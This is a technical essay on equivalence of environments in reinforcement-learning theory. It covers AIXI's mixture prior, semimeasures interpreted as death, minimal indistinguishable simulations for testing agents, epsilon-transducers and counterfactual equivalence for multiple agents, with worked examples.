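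The universal machine is deterministic, so the coin tosses in E and L have to come from the program. Each program consists of a fixed part that describes the game, followed by bits that serve as tosses. If the first toss is heads, both programs reward a first guess of heads and not of tails. They differ only in when the machine reads the bit. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs that conflict with the history. A win with heads eliminates the continuations of E and L in which the coin landed tails. This halves the weight of each and leaves R's weight unchanged, which is why R gains.

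Only the total weight of the duplicates matters, and it depends on the programming language. Leike constructs a language in which every program comes in 2ᵐ versions of equal weight, one for each choice of which of the first m steps have the agent's two actions swapped. When the versions are averaged, the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of the percepts in those steps, so every policy is optimal if the agent cares only about those steps. The equivalent in one round of the guessing game would be to give "heads wins" and "tails wins" equal weight.

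None of this depends on the goal being a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI maximise any continuous function of the complete history, and E and L remain interchangeable for all these goals. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if the only reward were 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, waiting one more step would always be better.

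### Equal everywhere, equal on the path, equal so far

Equality under every policy is easy to confuse with two weaker relations, neither of which makes hypotheses interchangeable.

| Relation between two environments | Can evidence separate them later? | Can exchanging them alter AIXI's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal under every policy | No | No |
| Equal under the policy the agent follows | Only if the agent departs from that policy | Yes |
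| Same probability for the history so far | Yes | Yes |

A fair guessing game and one that turns into the rigged game after round 100 give the same probability to every history of 100 rounds. Through round 100, an agent can't tell them apart under any policy, and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. But an agent in round 100 should care which game it is in, because from round 101 on, guessing heads earns an average reward of 1/2 per round in the fair game and 1 in the other.

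Leike's *dogmatic prior* is a more drastic example of environments that are equal under the policy followed. It can use any computable deterministic policy π, even "do nothing". Each environment ν has a twin that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The prior moves 99% of ν's weight to the twin. As long as the agent follows π, nothing it observes can alter the 99-to-1 odds. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, any departure from π is worth at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.01. Merging each twin into its original because they agree on all the data the agent will ever collect would remove the penalty for departing from π, and AIXI might then act quite differently.

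If the agent gave every action positive probability at every history, two environments that were equal under its policy would be equal under every policy. But AIXI does not need to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal for it. Such a policy takes one action at each history and leaves the others untried.

### What AIXI learns, and about which actions

The main positive result is that the agent learns the value of the policy it actually follows. Suppose the true environment μ is in the class and its probabilities add up to 1. Leike proves that, for any policy π the agent follows, the difference between V(π, ξ | h) and V(π, μ | h) goes to 0 with probability 1 as the history h grows.

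ξ is a sum that includes the term w(μ)·μ, so it gives every history at least w(μ) times its true probability. The proof then uses a theorem on merging beliefs to show that, if the agent follows π, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to any future event goes to 0. With rewards between 0 and 1, that difference also bounds the error in the value.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the older result that the expected squared errors of ξ, summed over all time, are at most K(μ)·ln 2. More generally, the bound is ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true environment, so counting duplicates lowers it. The bound is 6.93 for a 10-bit program alone and 6.53 if E and L both count, with their joint weight of 3/2048.

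No comparable result holds for actions the agent never takes. Leike presents a theorem by Orseau that uses an environment μ with two actions. Action β always pays 1/2. Action α starts a detour that pays nothing and, if it begins at step t, leaves only a fraction 1/t of the remaining value. Suppose AIXI took the detour infinitely often. The true value of its policy at the start of each detour would approach 0, and by the convergence result, so would its own estimate. But μ is deterministic, so its weight never falls below the prior w(μ), and in μ the agent could always collect 1/2 per step by taking β. So AIXI's estimate of the value of its best option can't fall below w(μ)/2. AIXI must therefore stop taking α after some step.

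Suppose a second environment is identical up to that step but from then on gives a reward of 1 for every α. AIXI keeps taking β, so it receives 1/2 per step instead of 1 and never observes anything that would correct it. The two environments are equal under the policy AIXI follows, and its predictions for that policy are right in both. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The size of the class matters here. In MDPs with finitely many states, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent's value converges to the best possible if it looks further and further ahead as time passes. For general environments, Leike proves that Thompson sampling approaches the optimal value on average. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then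 draws again. Duplicates are harmless here too, because drawing E or L leads to the same policy, and the chance of drawing one of them is the sum of their weights.

The same is true of information-seeking agents, which choose actions by how much they expect to learn about which hypothesis is true. Leike writes their objective as a weighted average of the distances between each hypothesis's predictions and the mixture's. Splitting a hypothesis into two copies leaves that average unchanged, so even an agent that seeks only information has no reason to investigate when the coin falls.

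### Probability that goes missing

Some programs print a few percepts and then stop printing. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can filter these out in advance, so AIXI's class has to include environments whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. Such an assignment is a *semimeasure*, and the missing probability is 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a). The factorisation of history probabilities doesn't require a total of 1, so two programs with the same semimeasure are still one hypothesis, even if one halts and the other computes forever without printing. The meaning of the missing probability is still open, and it determines which other environments a semimeasure can represent.

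When the probabilities of the next percept sum to less than 1, Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. An agent that receives no percept can take no further action, since a policy chooses actions only after complete histories. They prove that every policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where the probabilities sum to 1 and the shortfall becomes the probability of entering a permanent state with reward 0. The two environments produce different histories, because the second has an extra percept for death, but a reward-maximising agent will behave the same way in both.

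Assigning death a value of zero is arbitrary, and it affects behaviour. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, actions 1 and 2 give rewards of 1 and 2, but action 2 also ends the interaction with probability 1/2 each time, before the reward arrives. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has value 1 and always taking action 2 has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1, while death still counts as 0. The values become −2 and −1/3, so the dangerous policy is now better. In an environment with no missing probability, the subtraction would lower both values by 3 and preserve their order. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value, and that if all rewards are negative,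 it seeks death.

On this reading, survival is evidence of safety. Any semimeasure has a *normalised* version, which removes the risk of death by rescaling the probabilities of the possible percepts to add up to 1 at each step. Each time the agent survives a step with a 1/2 risk of death, the odds in favour of the normalised version double, so after ten such steps they have grown by a factor of 1,024. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its own risk tends to 0 even if the danger is real, because the agent never observes death, the only event that would count as evidence of danger. With a constant risk of 1/2, though, only one run in 1,024 lasts the ten steps needed for the odds to grow that much.

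The agent gets the evidence only if it takes risks. Suppose one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never learns whether the cliff is deadly, and it keeps its initial odds between the deadly environment and a harmless one. Martin and colleagues use the normalised version as the harmless environment, but its formula divides by zero where death is certain, so the harmless percepts after a jump would need another definition. AIXI would also keep its initial odds between the deadly environment and any other that differs from it only after a jump.

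Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance, since a program that prints nothing more has only stopped predicting. A semimeasure then represents the set of all ordinary probability distributions that distribute the missing probability among the possible continuations. To choose between policies, they use the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected value over that set.

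When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation has reward 0 forever, so this reading gives the same values as death does. The values differ in the example with rewards of 1 and 2, where the worst continuation has reward 1 at each step, which adds 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2. A third option is to normalise and ignore the missing part.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
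|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalised away | 1 | 2 |

The first policy is better if missing probability is treated as death, and the second is better under the other two treatments. The three treatments also disagree about which environments count as the same. If missing probability is death, the semimeasure is equivalent, for a reward maximiser, to an environment with an explicit zero-reward state. If it is ignorance, that environment is at most one member of the set. If each environment is normalised separately, the hypothesis that action 2 is dangerous becomes identical to the hypothesis that it is safe and always gives reward 2, so the odds between them no longer double after each survival.

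Wyeth and Hutter leave the question open. The worst-case value has a technical advantage, because an algorithm can approximate it from below for suitable goals, which is not generally possible for the death reading with negative rewards. But they concede that ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism, and suggest that a well-justified way of normalising might work better.

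## The smallest simulated world an agent cannot tell from the original

AIXI adds the weights of mechanisms that respond alike, so it never has to choose between them, but someone who builds an environment does. *AI in a vat*, by Rosas and colleagues, is about a tester who wants to try out an AI agent in a simulated world before anyone uses the agent in the real one. The full simulation may need too much computing power to run, so the tester looks for the least demanding simulation that no agent, however capable, could tell from the full one.

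The tester knows nothing about the agent's policy, so the smaller simulation has to be equal to the full one under every policy. It can be smaller because the two may differ in their hidden states. Rosas and colleagues compare three ways to shrink the simulation: merging hidden states, merging histories, and removing linear dependence between states.

### What the simulation has to preserve

An environment's *interface* gives the probability of each finite output sequence given each action sequence of the same length. It is the factor μ(o₁…oₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) from the first section, so two environments have the same interface exactly when they are equal under every policy.

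Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) prove in *From monoliths to modules* that some transducer generates an interface if and only if later actions never alter the probabilities of earlier outputs. The "only if" half holds because a transducer has not yet received the later actions when it produces an output. The "if" half holds because a machine whose state is the whole history can generate any such interface. In state h, given action a, it outputs o with probability μ(o | h, a) and moves to the state hao. Its memory grows without limit, and Rosas and colleagues name it after Funes, the Borges character who can't forget anything.

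Their example is a robot with a deck of cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and after either action it sees only the colour of the new top card. In a four-card version with two red cards and two black ones, if the deck starts shuffled and unseen, a simulation that tracks every card has 4! = 24 hidden states.

To calculate the interface of such a model, we can collect the probabilities κ(o, s′ | s, a) for each action and output into a matrix T(o | a), with a column for each present state s and a row for each next state s′. If p is the vector of starting probabilities and **1** is a vector of ones, then

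μ(o₁…oₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = **1**ᵀ · T(oₘ | aₘ) · … · T(o₁ | a₁) · p.

The matrix product carries out the sum over hidden paths from the first section.

### Merging hidden states

The robot can't tell one red card from another, so two arrangements with the same pattern of colours are bisimilar. Moving the top card leads both to the same new pattern, and shuffling leads both to each of the six possible patterns with probability 1/6. Merging arrangements that share a pattern reduces the 24 states to six. For a full deck of 52 cards, merging reduces about 8 × 10⁶⁷ arrangements to about 5 × 10¹⁴ patterns.

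Merging bisimilar states preserves the interface only if bisimulation constrains the output and the next group jointly. Definition 5 in *AI in a vat* constrains them separately. As the first section showed, this lets a state that always repeats its first symbol share a group with one that never does. If the tester merged those two states, the merged state would have no definite rule, because an output of 0 would have to lead to a different group for each original state.

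The error first appears in Proposition 1, which equates bisimulations with reductions that preserve the interface. The proof uses the probability of the next group *given the output*, which the definition doesn't supply. The proof works with the joint condition. The separate conditions are also enough when the output and the next state are independent given the current state and the action, as rewards and next states were in the second section.

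Even with the right definition, merging bisimilar states may not produce the smallest machine. The early-toss machine E and the late-toss machine L of the guessing game show this. Both become complete transducers if any action at the start counts as the wait and the machine shows a blank forever once the game is over. E then has four states (the start, H, T and the end) and L has three (the start, N and the end). No two states of E are bisimilar, so merging cannot shrink E, although L has the same interface with only three states.

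### Merging histories

The tester can avoid this by ignoring the hidden states and using only the interface. Histories that give the same predictions for every future action sequence are grouped into one causal state. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) uses these causal states as the states of a transducer called the *ε-transducer*. Reinforcement learning theorists have used the same construction under the name "instrumental states".

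Given action a, the ε-transducer outputs o with the probability that its current class predicts, then moves to the class of the history extended by a and o. This next class is the same for every history in the current class, because the predictions after o can be computed from the predictions before it by dividing by the probability of o. The current state, the action and the output therefore determine the next state, a property Barnett and Crutchfield call *unifilar*. An observer who knows the machine's current state can work out every later state from the actions and outputs.

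A causal state can summarise a very long history. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, which has no actions, is a source of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict the next one as well as possible, because a run of 1s can be longer than that. But the observer only needs to remember whether the length of the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1, and if it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely.

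The guessing game has three causal states: before the wait, after the blank, and after the result. They are the same for E and L, because the definition uses only the interface.

The deck of four cards has six colour patterns but eleven causal states. There is one state before the robot has seen any cards, and there are two after it has seen one card, one for each colour. Two more states follow red then black and black then red, because the robot still doesn't know the order of the other two cards. After two cards of the same colour, or any three cards, it knows the whole pattern, which gives the remaining six states, one for each pattern.

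Rosas and colleagues' shorter recipe for their deck, counting the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, is too coarse. The histories "red, black" and "black, red" have the same counts and give the same predictions for the next two cards. But the robot moves cards to the bottom instead of removing them, so the third move brings the first card back to the top. That card is certain to be red after "red, black" and black after "black, red".

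Causal states are a *minimal sufficient statistic* of the history. A statistic is any function f of the history, and it is sufficient for prediction if knowing f(h) gives the same predictions as knowing h. If f is sufficient and f(h) = f(h′), then h and h′ give the same predictions and belong to the same causal state. So f(h) determines the causal state, and no sufficient statistic can be coarser than the causal states.

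Barnett and Crutchfield measure the size of such a summary by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to record it. Even the smallest summary can contain more information than the past and the future share. Take a source that never produces two 0s in a row and chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability after every 1. Its causal state is the last symbol, which is 1 two-thirds of the time. Recording that state takes about 0.92 bits, but the past and the future share only about 0.25 bits.

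### Why every predictive model ends in the same place

Merging bisimilar states gave different results for E and L, but Theorem 3 in *AI in a vat* rules this out for a large family of models. Rosas and colleagues call a model *predictive* if its state provides no information about future outputs beyond what the history and the future actions provide. L is predictive, but E is not, because after the blank its state determines which guess will win, while the history gives each guess a chance of 1/2. By the theorem, bisimulation reduces every predictive model of an interface to the ε-transducer, up to the names of the states.

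To see why, suppose the machine can be in state s after history h. The future outputs depend on the past only through the state, so s gives the same predictions as s and h together. Since the model is predictive, h alone also gives these predictions. Every reachable state therefore gives the same predictions as some causal state, and we can group the states by the causal state they match.

This grouping is a bisimulation. States in the same group give each output o the same probability. After action a and output o, every state the machine might have moved to makes the same predictions as the history hao. These next states are therefore all in one group, which is the same for every state in the original group. No coarser bisimulation exists, because bisimilar states make the same predictions.

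The joint condition on the output and the next group matters here too. Separate conditions would merge the two starting beliefs in the colour machine of the second section, as weak belief bisimulation does. The result would be smaller than the ε-transducer and have the wrong interface.

A tester can turn any hidden-state model into a predictive one by replacing its states with belief states, since a belief is a function of the history. In E, this replaces H and T with an even mixture of the two, which leaves three belief states. L already has three, and both machines give the same ε-transducer. Two designers who assume different hidden states for the same environment will agree if they compare the beliefs an observer could hold rather than the hidden states themselves.

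*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* has a closely related theorem, that causal states are the coarsest bisimilar partition of the environment. This is true if the environment's states are histories or beliefs, but not if they are the hidden states of a POMDP. E, which has four hidden states and three causal states, is a counterexample.

Rosas and colleagues conclude from the uniqueness of the ε-transducer that its causal states limit what any agent can learn through the interface. An agent must distinguish all of these states to predict as well as possible, and no observation can justify a finer distinction. A simulator with finite memory may be unable to represent them all, since even a machine with two hidden states can have infinitely many causal states.

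### Tests and linear dependence

*Predictive state representations* describe a causal state by a list of numbers instead of a label. A *test* is a sequence of future actions and a sequence of outputs, and its prediction is the probability of those outputs if the agent takes those actions. Two histories belong to the same causal state when every test has the same prediction after both. Baltieri and colleagues therefore describe the ε-transducer as an idealised predictive state representation that uses every test. In practice, people choose a finite set of *core tests* whose predictions determine all the others, usually by linear formulas.

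A variant of the example of the child who can ask one parent about its career shows how few numbers this may take. Suppose the machine first shows one of four colours, each with probability 1/4, and the colour determines what both parents would answer.

| Colour | Mother would answer | Father would answer | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | banker | banker | BB |
| Green | banker | doctor | BD |
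| Blue | doctor | banker | DB |
| Yellow | doctor | doctor | DD |

The child then asks one parent, hears the answer, and sees blanks from then on. Counting the start and end states, the machine has six states, and no two are bisimilar. It is predictive because the colour reveals the state, so it is the ε-transducer. No ordinary transducer with fewer states has the same interface. After each colour, the answer either parent would give is certain, so every state the machine might then be in must give those answers. The four colours therefore need four different states.

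But two core tests are enough to describe the child's situation after the colour: "banker, if I ask my mother" and "banker, if I ask my father". The four colours correspond to the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are the corners of a square. The corners are linearly dependent, in the sense that

predictions of DD = predictions of BD + predictions of DB − predictions of BB.

For the mother's answer "banker", for example, the relation is 0 = 1 + 0 − 1. Bisimulation can't use such a relation because it can only merge one state with another.

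Theorem 2 in *AI in a vat* concerns machines that can exploit it, called *generalised transducers*. They use the same matrix product as ordinary transducers, but their matrices and starting vector can have negative entries. In our example, we can delete DD and, after yellow, give BD and DB weights of 1 each and BB a weight of −1. The weights add up to 1, and the machine correctly gives "doctor" probability 1 for both parents. It now has five states, and every agent will observe what it would have observed with six.

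### How far linear reduction can go

Rosas and colleagues use the *canonical dimension* d to measure how far a machine can be reduced. Each test has a vector whose entries are the probabilities of the test's outputs from each hidden state, and d is the number of these vectors that are linearly independent. If the machine has n states, tests of up to n − 1 steps are enough to find d. By Theorem 2, a generalised transducer with d < n can always be reduced by a linear transformation. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, finds the independent directions and gives the smaller matrices.

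Theorem 1 covers the case d = n, and says that no transducer with fewer states can then generate the same interface. The guessing game is a counterexample if the interface belongs to one given start. These are four of the test vectors for E:

| Test | Start | H | T | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads, see 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess heads, see 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any action, see a blank; then guess heads, see 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
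| Any action, see a blank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows are linearly independent, so d = n = 4, and yet L has three states and the same interface.

The theorem does hold if the smaller machine must be able to imitate the original from every starting state. With m states, the smaller machine can only produce mixtures of m sets of predictions, and at most m of these mixtures can be linearly independent. The requirement is weaker if the simulation always begins in the same way. In the guessing game, for example, the smaller machine never needs to imitate a machine that is known to be in H.

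For a given start, a better measure is the rank of a table with a row for each history and a column for each test, called the system dynamics matrix in research on predictive state representations. The rank is at most the number of hidden states, for the same reason that n states allowed at most n independent predictions in the second section. The guessing game has rank 3, so no model of it is smaller than L. The three beliefs possible in E span only three dimensions, and reducing E to that size by linear algebra also requires discarding the directions outside that span.

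| Machine | States after merging bisimilar ones | Canonical dimension | Causal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, early toss (E) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Guessing game, late toss (L) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Deck of four cards | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Two parents and four colours | 6 | 5 | 6 |

No column always has the smallest number. The smallest model may not be predictive. With the deck, six patterns generate the interface, but an observer who follows along needs eleven states of knowledge. If the tester requires ordinary probabilities but not a predictive model, the smallest machine may be hard to find. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding it, and point out that the problem isn't fully solved even for hidden Markov models, which are transducers without actions.

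### Efficiency against interpretability

Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose. Generalised transducers can have the fewest dimensions, but their hidden states don't describe anything that could happen. After yellow, the reduced machine is in BB with "probability" −1, and no simulator can draw a state with that probability. At every step, the ordinary six-state machine is in a definite state that a tester can record and inspect.

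The visible outputs of a generalised transducer still have ordinary probabilities. A simulator can therefore store the vector of weights, calculate the probability of each output, draw an output, and update the vector. This is enough to run the test, though it gives the tester no account of what happened inside the world.

Having fewer dimensions saves work for someone who calculates exact probabilities, but perhaps not for someone who only wants to run the simulation many times. The six-state machine stores one of six labels, which takes less than three bits, whereas the generalised machine has to store five real numbers and multiply them by a matrix at every step.

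An ordinary model can also need less computation than its number of states suggests. Boyd and colleagues describe an agent that moves around a grid, with one transducer for its horizontal position and another for its vertical position. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the combined machine has 10,000 states, but the two parts have only 100 each and can be updated separately. Removing a few states could make the simulation slower and harder to understand if it destroyed this division.

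### Tracing a bad outcome backwards

A tester who sees an agent end up in a bad state will want to know how it got there. Rosas and colleagues call a transducer *reversible* if a second rule, given the next state and the action, produces the output and the previous state with the right probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the only candidate:

κᴿ(o, s | s′, a) = κ(o, s′ | s, a) · P(s) / P(s′ | a),

where P(s) is the probability of being in s before the action and P(s′ | a) that of being in s′ after it. The tester can start from the bad state and apply this rule repeatedly to generate possible pasts.

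Theorem 4 in *AI in a vat* gives the condition under which this works. Once we know the next state and the current action, the agent's other actions must give no further information about the previous state. Models without actions always satisfy this condition. So do models in which the next state and the action determine the previous state, such as a deck that the robot can only rotate in either direction.

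Shuffling can break the condition. If the deck starts in a known order, its arrangement just before a shuffle depends on how many cards the robot has moved, and the arrangement afterwards gives no information about that number. If the deck starts in random order, every arrangement is equally likely before the shuffle whatever the robot has done, so the condition holds. Whether the deck is an example of an irreversible interface, as Rosas and colleagues present it, therefore depends on its starting order.

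Even when a model isn't reversible, the tester can calculate *retrodictive beliefs*, which are the probabilities of the possible starting states given everything that happened afterwards. The tester multiplies each starting state's prior probability by that state's entry in the test vector for the observed history, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the tester starts the clock after the blank in the guessing game, and the agent guesses heads and loses. In E, the prior is 1/2 for H and 1/2 for T, and the entries for "guess heads, see 0" are 0 for H and 1 for T, so the coin had landed tails and a guess of tails would have won. In L, the state was N, where the coin had not yet landed, so a guess of tails would have had an even chance. The agent can't tell the two simulations apart under any policy, but they give the tester different explanations of the loss. Reducing E to its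 causal states leaves one fewer state but loses how the coin landed, which the tester wanted to know. Merging bisimilar states would have kept H and T separate.

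## Several agents sharing one environment

Asking whether a guess of tails would have won means comparing two runs of one world, with the same coin toss but different guesses. No single agent experiences both runs, so two environments can be equal under every policy and still relate the runs differently. Armstrong's paper, the source of the first section's definition of equality under every policy, also defines a stricter standard, *counterfactual equivalence*, for several agents that share an environment.

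### What the agents share

The agents do not meet or affect one another. Each follows its own policy and sees only its own history. But if two of them are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action, they move to the same next state and make the same observation.

Armstrong imagines a list that fixes in advance the outcome of every chance event over m turns. The list contains a starting state, a next state for each combination of state, action and turn, and an observation for each combination of state and turn. He calls it an environment policy, but we will call it a script to avoid confusion with the agents' policies. The probability of a script is the product of the probabilities of its entries, so the entries are independent.

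Let P(h | σ, π) be the probability of history h when the script is σ and the agent follows π. For a deterministic policy it is always 0 or 1. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent for m turns if, for any policies π₁, …, πₙ and any histories h₁, …, hₙ of at most m turns, they give the same value to

Σ_σ P(σ) · P(h₁ | σ, π₁) · … · P(hₙ | σ, πₙ).

This sum is the probability that the first agent sees h₁, the second sees h₂, and so on. With n = 1, it is the probability of a history under a policy, so counterfactual equivalence implies equality under every policy for m turns.

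### Three environments with the same odds

Armstrong uses three small environments to show that the converse is false. In each, the agent acts once. Action a leads to outcome x₁ or x₂, and action b leads to y₁ or y₂.

The first environment has one starting state, and a separate fair coin decides the outcome of each action. The second has two equally likely starting states that look the same to the agent. Action a leads to x₁ from one and x₂ from the other, while a fair coin still decides the outcome of action b. In the third environment, the starting state decides the outcome of both actions, so one starting state leads to x₁ under a and y₁ under b, and the other leads to x₂ under a and y₂ under b.

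| Environment | x₁ after a | y₁ after b | x₁ and y₁ | x₁ and y₂ | x₂ and y₁ | x₂ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Second | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Third | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The last four columns give the joint results for two agents, one taking a and the other b. A single agent acts only once, so what it sees depends only on the first two columns of probabilities, and all three environments are equal under every policy. But two agents can jointly see x₁ and y₂ in the first two environments and never in the third. The first two environments are counterfactually equivalent to each other but not to the third.

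Armstrong counts four scripts with positive probability in the second environment. His definition gives eight, each with probability 1/8, because a script also specifies what b would do from the starting state that did not occur. The eight scripts form four pairs, and no agents could tell apart the two scripts within a pair, so the joint probabilities are still 1/4.

### Moving all chance to the start

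The second environment moves one coin flip from the transitions to the choice of starting state. Armstrong proves that, for any POMDP and any number of turns m, all the randomness can be moved this way, giving a counterfactually equivalent POMDP with deterministic transitions and observations.

In the new environment, a state consists of an original state, a script and the number of the current turn. The environment draws a script at the start according to the scripts' probabilities, then looks up each next state and observation in that script. Agents that take the same actions under the same script receive the same observations in both environments, so the sum above has the same value in both.

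The construction creates far more states than necessary. The first environment has five states and two actions, hence ten combinations of state and action. With five possible starting states and five possible entries for each combination, there are 5 × 5¹⁰ = 48,828,125 scripts for a single turn. This count leaves out observations because each state is its own observation. Multiplying the number of scripts by five states and two turn numbers gives 488,281,250 states, though only four of the scripts have positive probability. Armstrong's hand-built version needs only eight states: four starting states, one for each pair of outcomes, and the four outcomes.

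The number of states grows with m. Armstrong says that it becomes countably infinite with unlimited turns, but countably many states are too few if the environment tosses a coin on every turn. Each starting state would have to fix an endless run of tosses, and each run has probability 0, so the probabilities of countably many starting states could not sum to 1.

In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) avoid this problem by enlarging the state space. Each state includes an infinite list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each step uses one to choose the next state. They call the result "equivalent" to the original, but they show this for one policy at a time. Suppose a number up to 1/2 leads to x₁ if the agent takes a and y₁ if it takes b, while a larger number leads to x₂ if it takes a and y₂ if it takes b. The same number then determines the outcome of both actions, so the transformation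 has turned Armstrong's first environment into his third.

This is not a problem for Ng and Jordan, who want to find the policy with the highest expected value. They estimate every policy's value on the same sample of random lists, and one policy's expected value does not depend on how another would have performed.

### Merging states can merge coins

Armstrong does not compare his standard with bisimulation, so the comparison here is inferred from the two definitions.

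His first two environments are counterfactually equivalent, but their starting states are not bisimilar. Action a leads to x₁ with probability 1/2 from the starting state of the first environment, and with probability 1 or 0 in the second, depending on the starting state. As in the guessing game, bisimulation distinguishes the environments because chance decides the outcome at different times.

For the opposite case, suppose that action a leads to state u and action b leads to state v. Both states look blank. In either one, the agent can only wait, and a fair coin then shows heads or tails. The states u and v are bisimilar, so a designer who wants a smaller machine would merge them into one state w. The starting states of the original and merged machines are also bisimilar, and no single agent can tell the machines apart.

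Now let two agents share the environment, one taking a and the other b. In the original machine, the script has separate entries for u and v, so the agents' coins are independent and both agents see heads with probability 1/4. In the merged machine, the bisimilar states u and v have become the single state w. Both agents are in w on the same turn and share one script entry, so they always see the same face, and both see heads with probability 1/2.

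So neither counterfactual equivalence nor bisimulation implies the other, although each implies equality under every policy.

The designer can avoid the problem by making all the random choices at the start, before merging states. The original machine then has four starting states, one for each pair of tosses. Merging can combine "u, about to show heads" with "v, about to show heads", but it cannot combine any of the four starting states with each other, because no two respond the same way to both a and b. The probability that both agents see heads is still 1/4.

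In a deterministic environment that runs for m turns, each starting state fixes a complete table of responses to action sequences. Two starting states are bisimilar over those m turns exactly when they have the same table. Armstrong shows, in proving a later theorem, that counterfactually equivalent deterministic environments give each table the same total probability. Two environments are therefore counterfactually equivalent if and only if their deterministic versions give the same probability to each group of bisimilar starting states.

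### When a single agent could care

These joint probabilities matter to an agent only if its goal depends on more than its own history. For example, the goal might compare what happened with what would have happened under another action.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it (0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients), while the first kills nobody. An agent that subtracts this harm from the survival rate values the first treatment at 0.8 and the second at 0.7. It would prefer a harmless treatment with 75% survival to the second treatment, but not to the first.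 Yet if the agent sees only who survives, a world in which a drug works in the first way is equal under every policy to one in which it works in the second way.

The correlation can also reverse a choice between two given actions. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes a judge who can release an arrestee or set cash bail. The chance of a new arrest before trial is 1/6 after release and 1/7 with bail. The judge scores 1 for releasing someone who would have offended only under bail, and 1/2 for setting bail that prevents an offence.

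If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents an offence with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7 and causes one with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Bail then scores 1/14 on average and release scores 5/42, so release is better by 1/21. Suppose instead that everyone who would offend under bail would also offend after release. Then bail never causes an offence and prevents one with probability 1/6 − 1/7 = 1/42. Bail scores 1/84 on average and release scores 0, so the judge should set bail.

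Gelman and Mikhaeil devised this scoring rule for a game of Russian roulette, where it recommends the deadlier gun if the outcomes are independent. They object that such preferences violate the usual axioms of rational choice. Koch and colleagues reply that the axioms hold if the preferences are about the outcomes of all the available actions, including those not taken. This answers the objection, but it is not a reason to adopt the preferences.

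Koch and colleagues prove that an agent with regret can ignore the correlation if its utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each action's outcome. One example is an agent that cares about the plain difference between its reward and the other action's reward. With only two actions, any agent with this kind of utility ranks policies just as some agent without regret would.

The child who asks a parent what career to pursue is in a different position, because the answer determines what the child will want. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if what it learns depends only on the environment. If the parents answer independently, the process is not uninfluenceable, because the mother might say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the right answer would then depend on which parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that if no policy can shift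 the expected result of learning, the process can be made uninfluenceable in expectation by replacing the set of environments with another that has the same transition probabilities. In this example, the replacement could be environments in which the parents always agree.

### Whether anyone could find out

None of these agents can learn the correlation from its own experience. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that testing two treatments on separate samples of patients generally gives a different joint distribution from the one for a single patient, and that specifying the single-patient distribution in a causal model does not provide an experiment to measure it.

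Knowing every transition probability also doesn't determine what would have happened under a different action. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states. One action leads to them with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. For each action, the environment divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the states in some order, giving each state a share equal to its probability. A single random number then picks the next state for either action. The order doesn't affect the transition probabilities, but if the first action led to state 2, the other would certainly have led to state 3 when the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and to state 4 when the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

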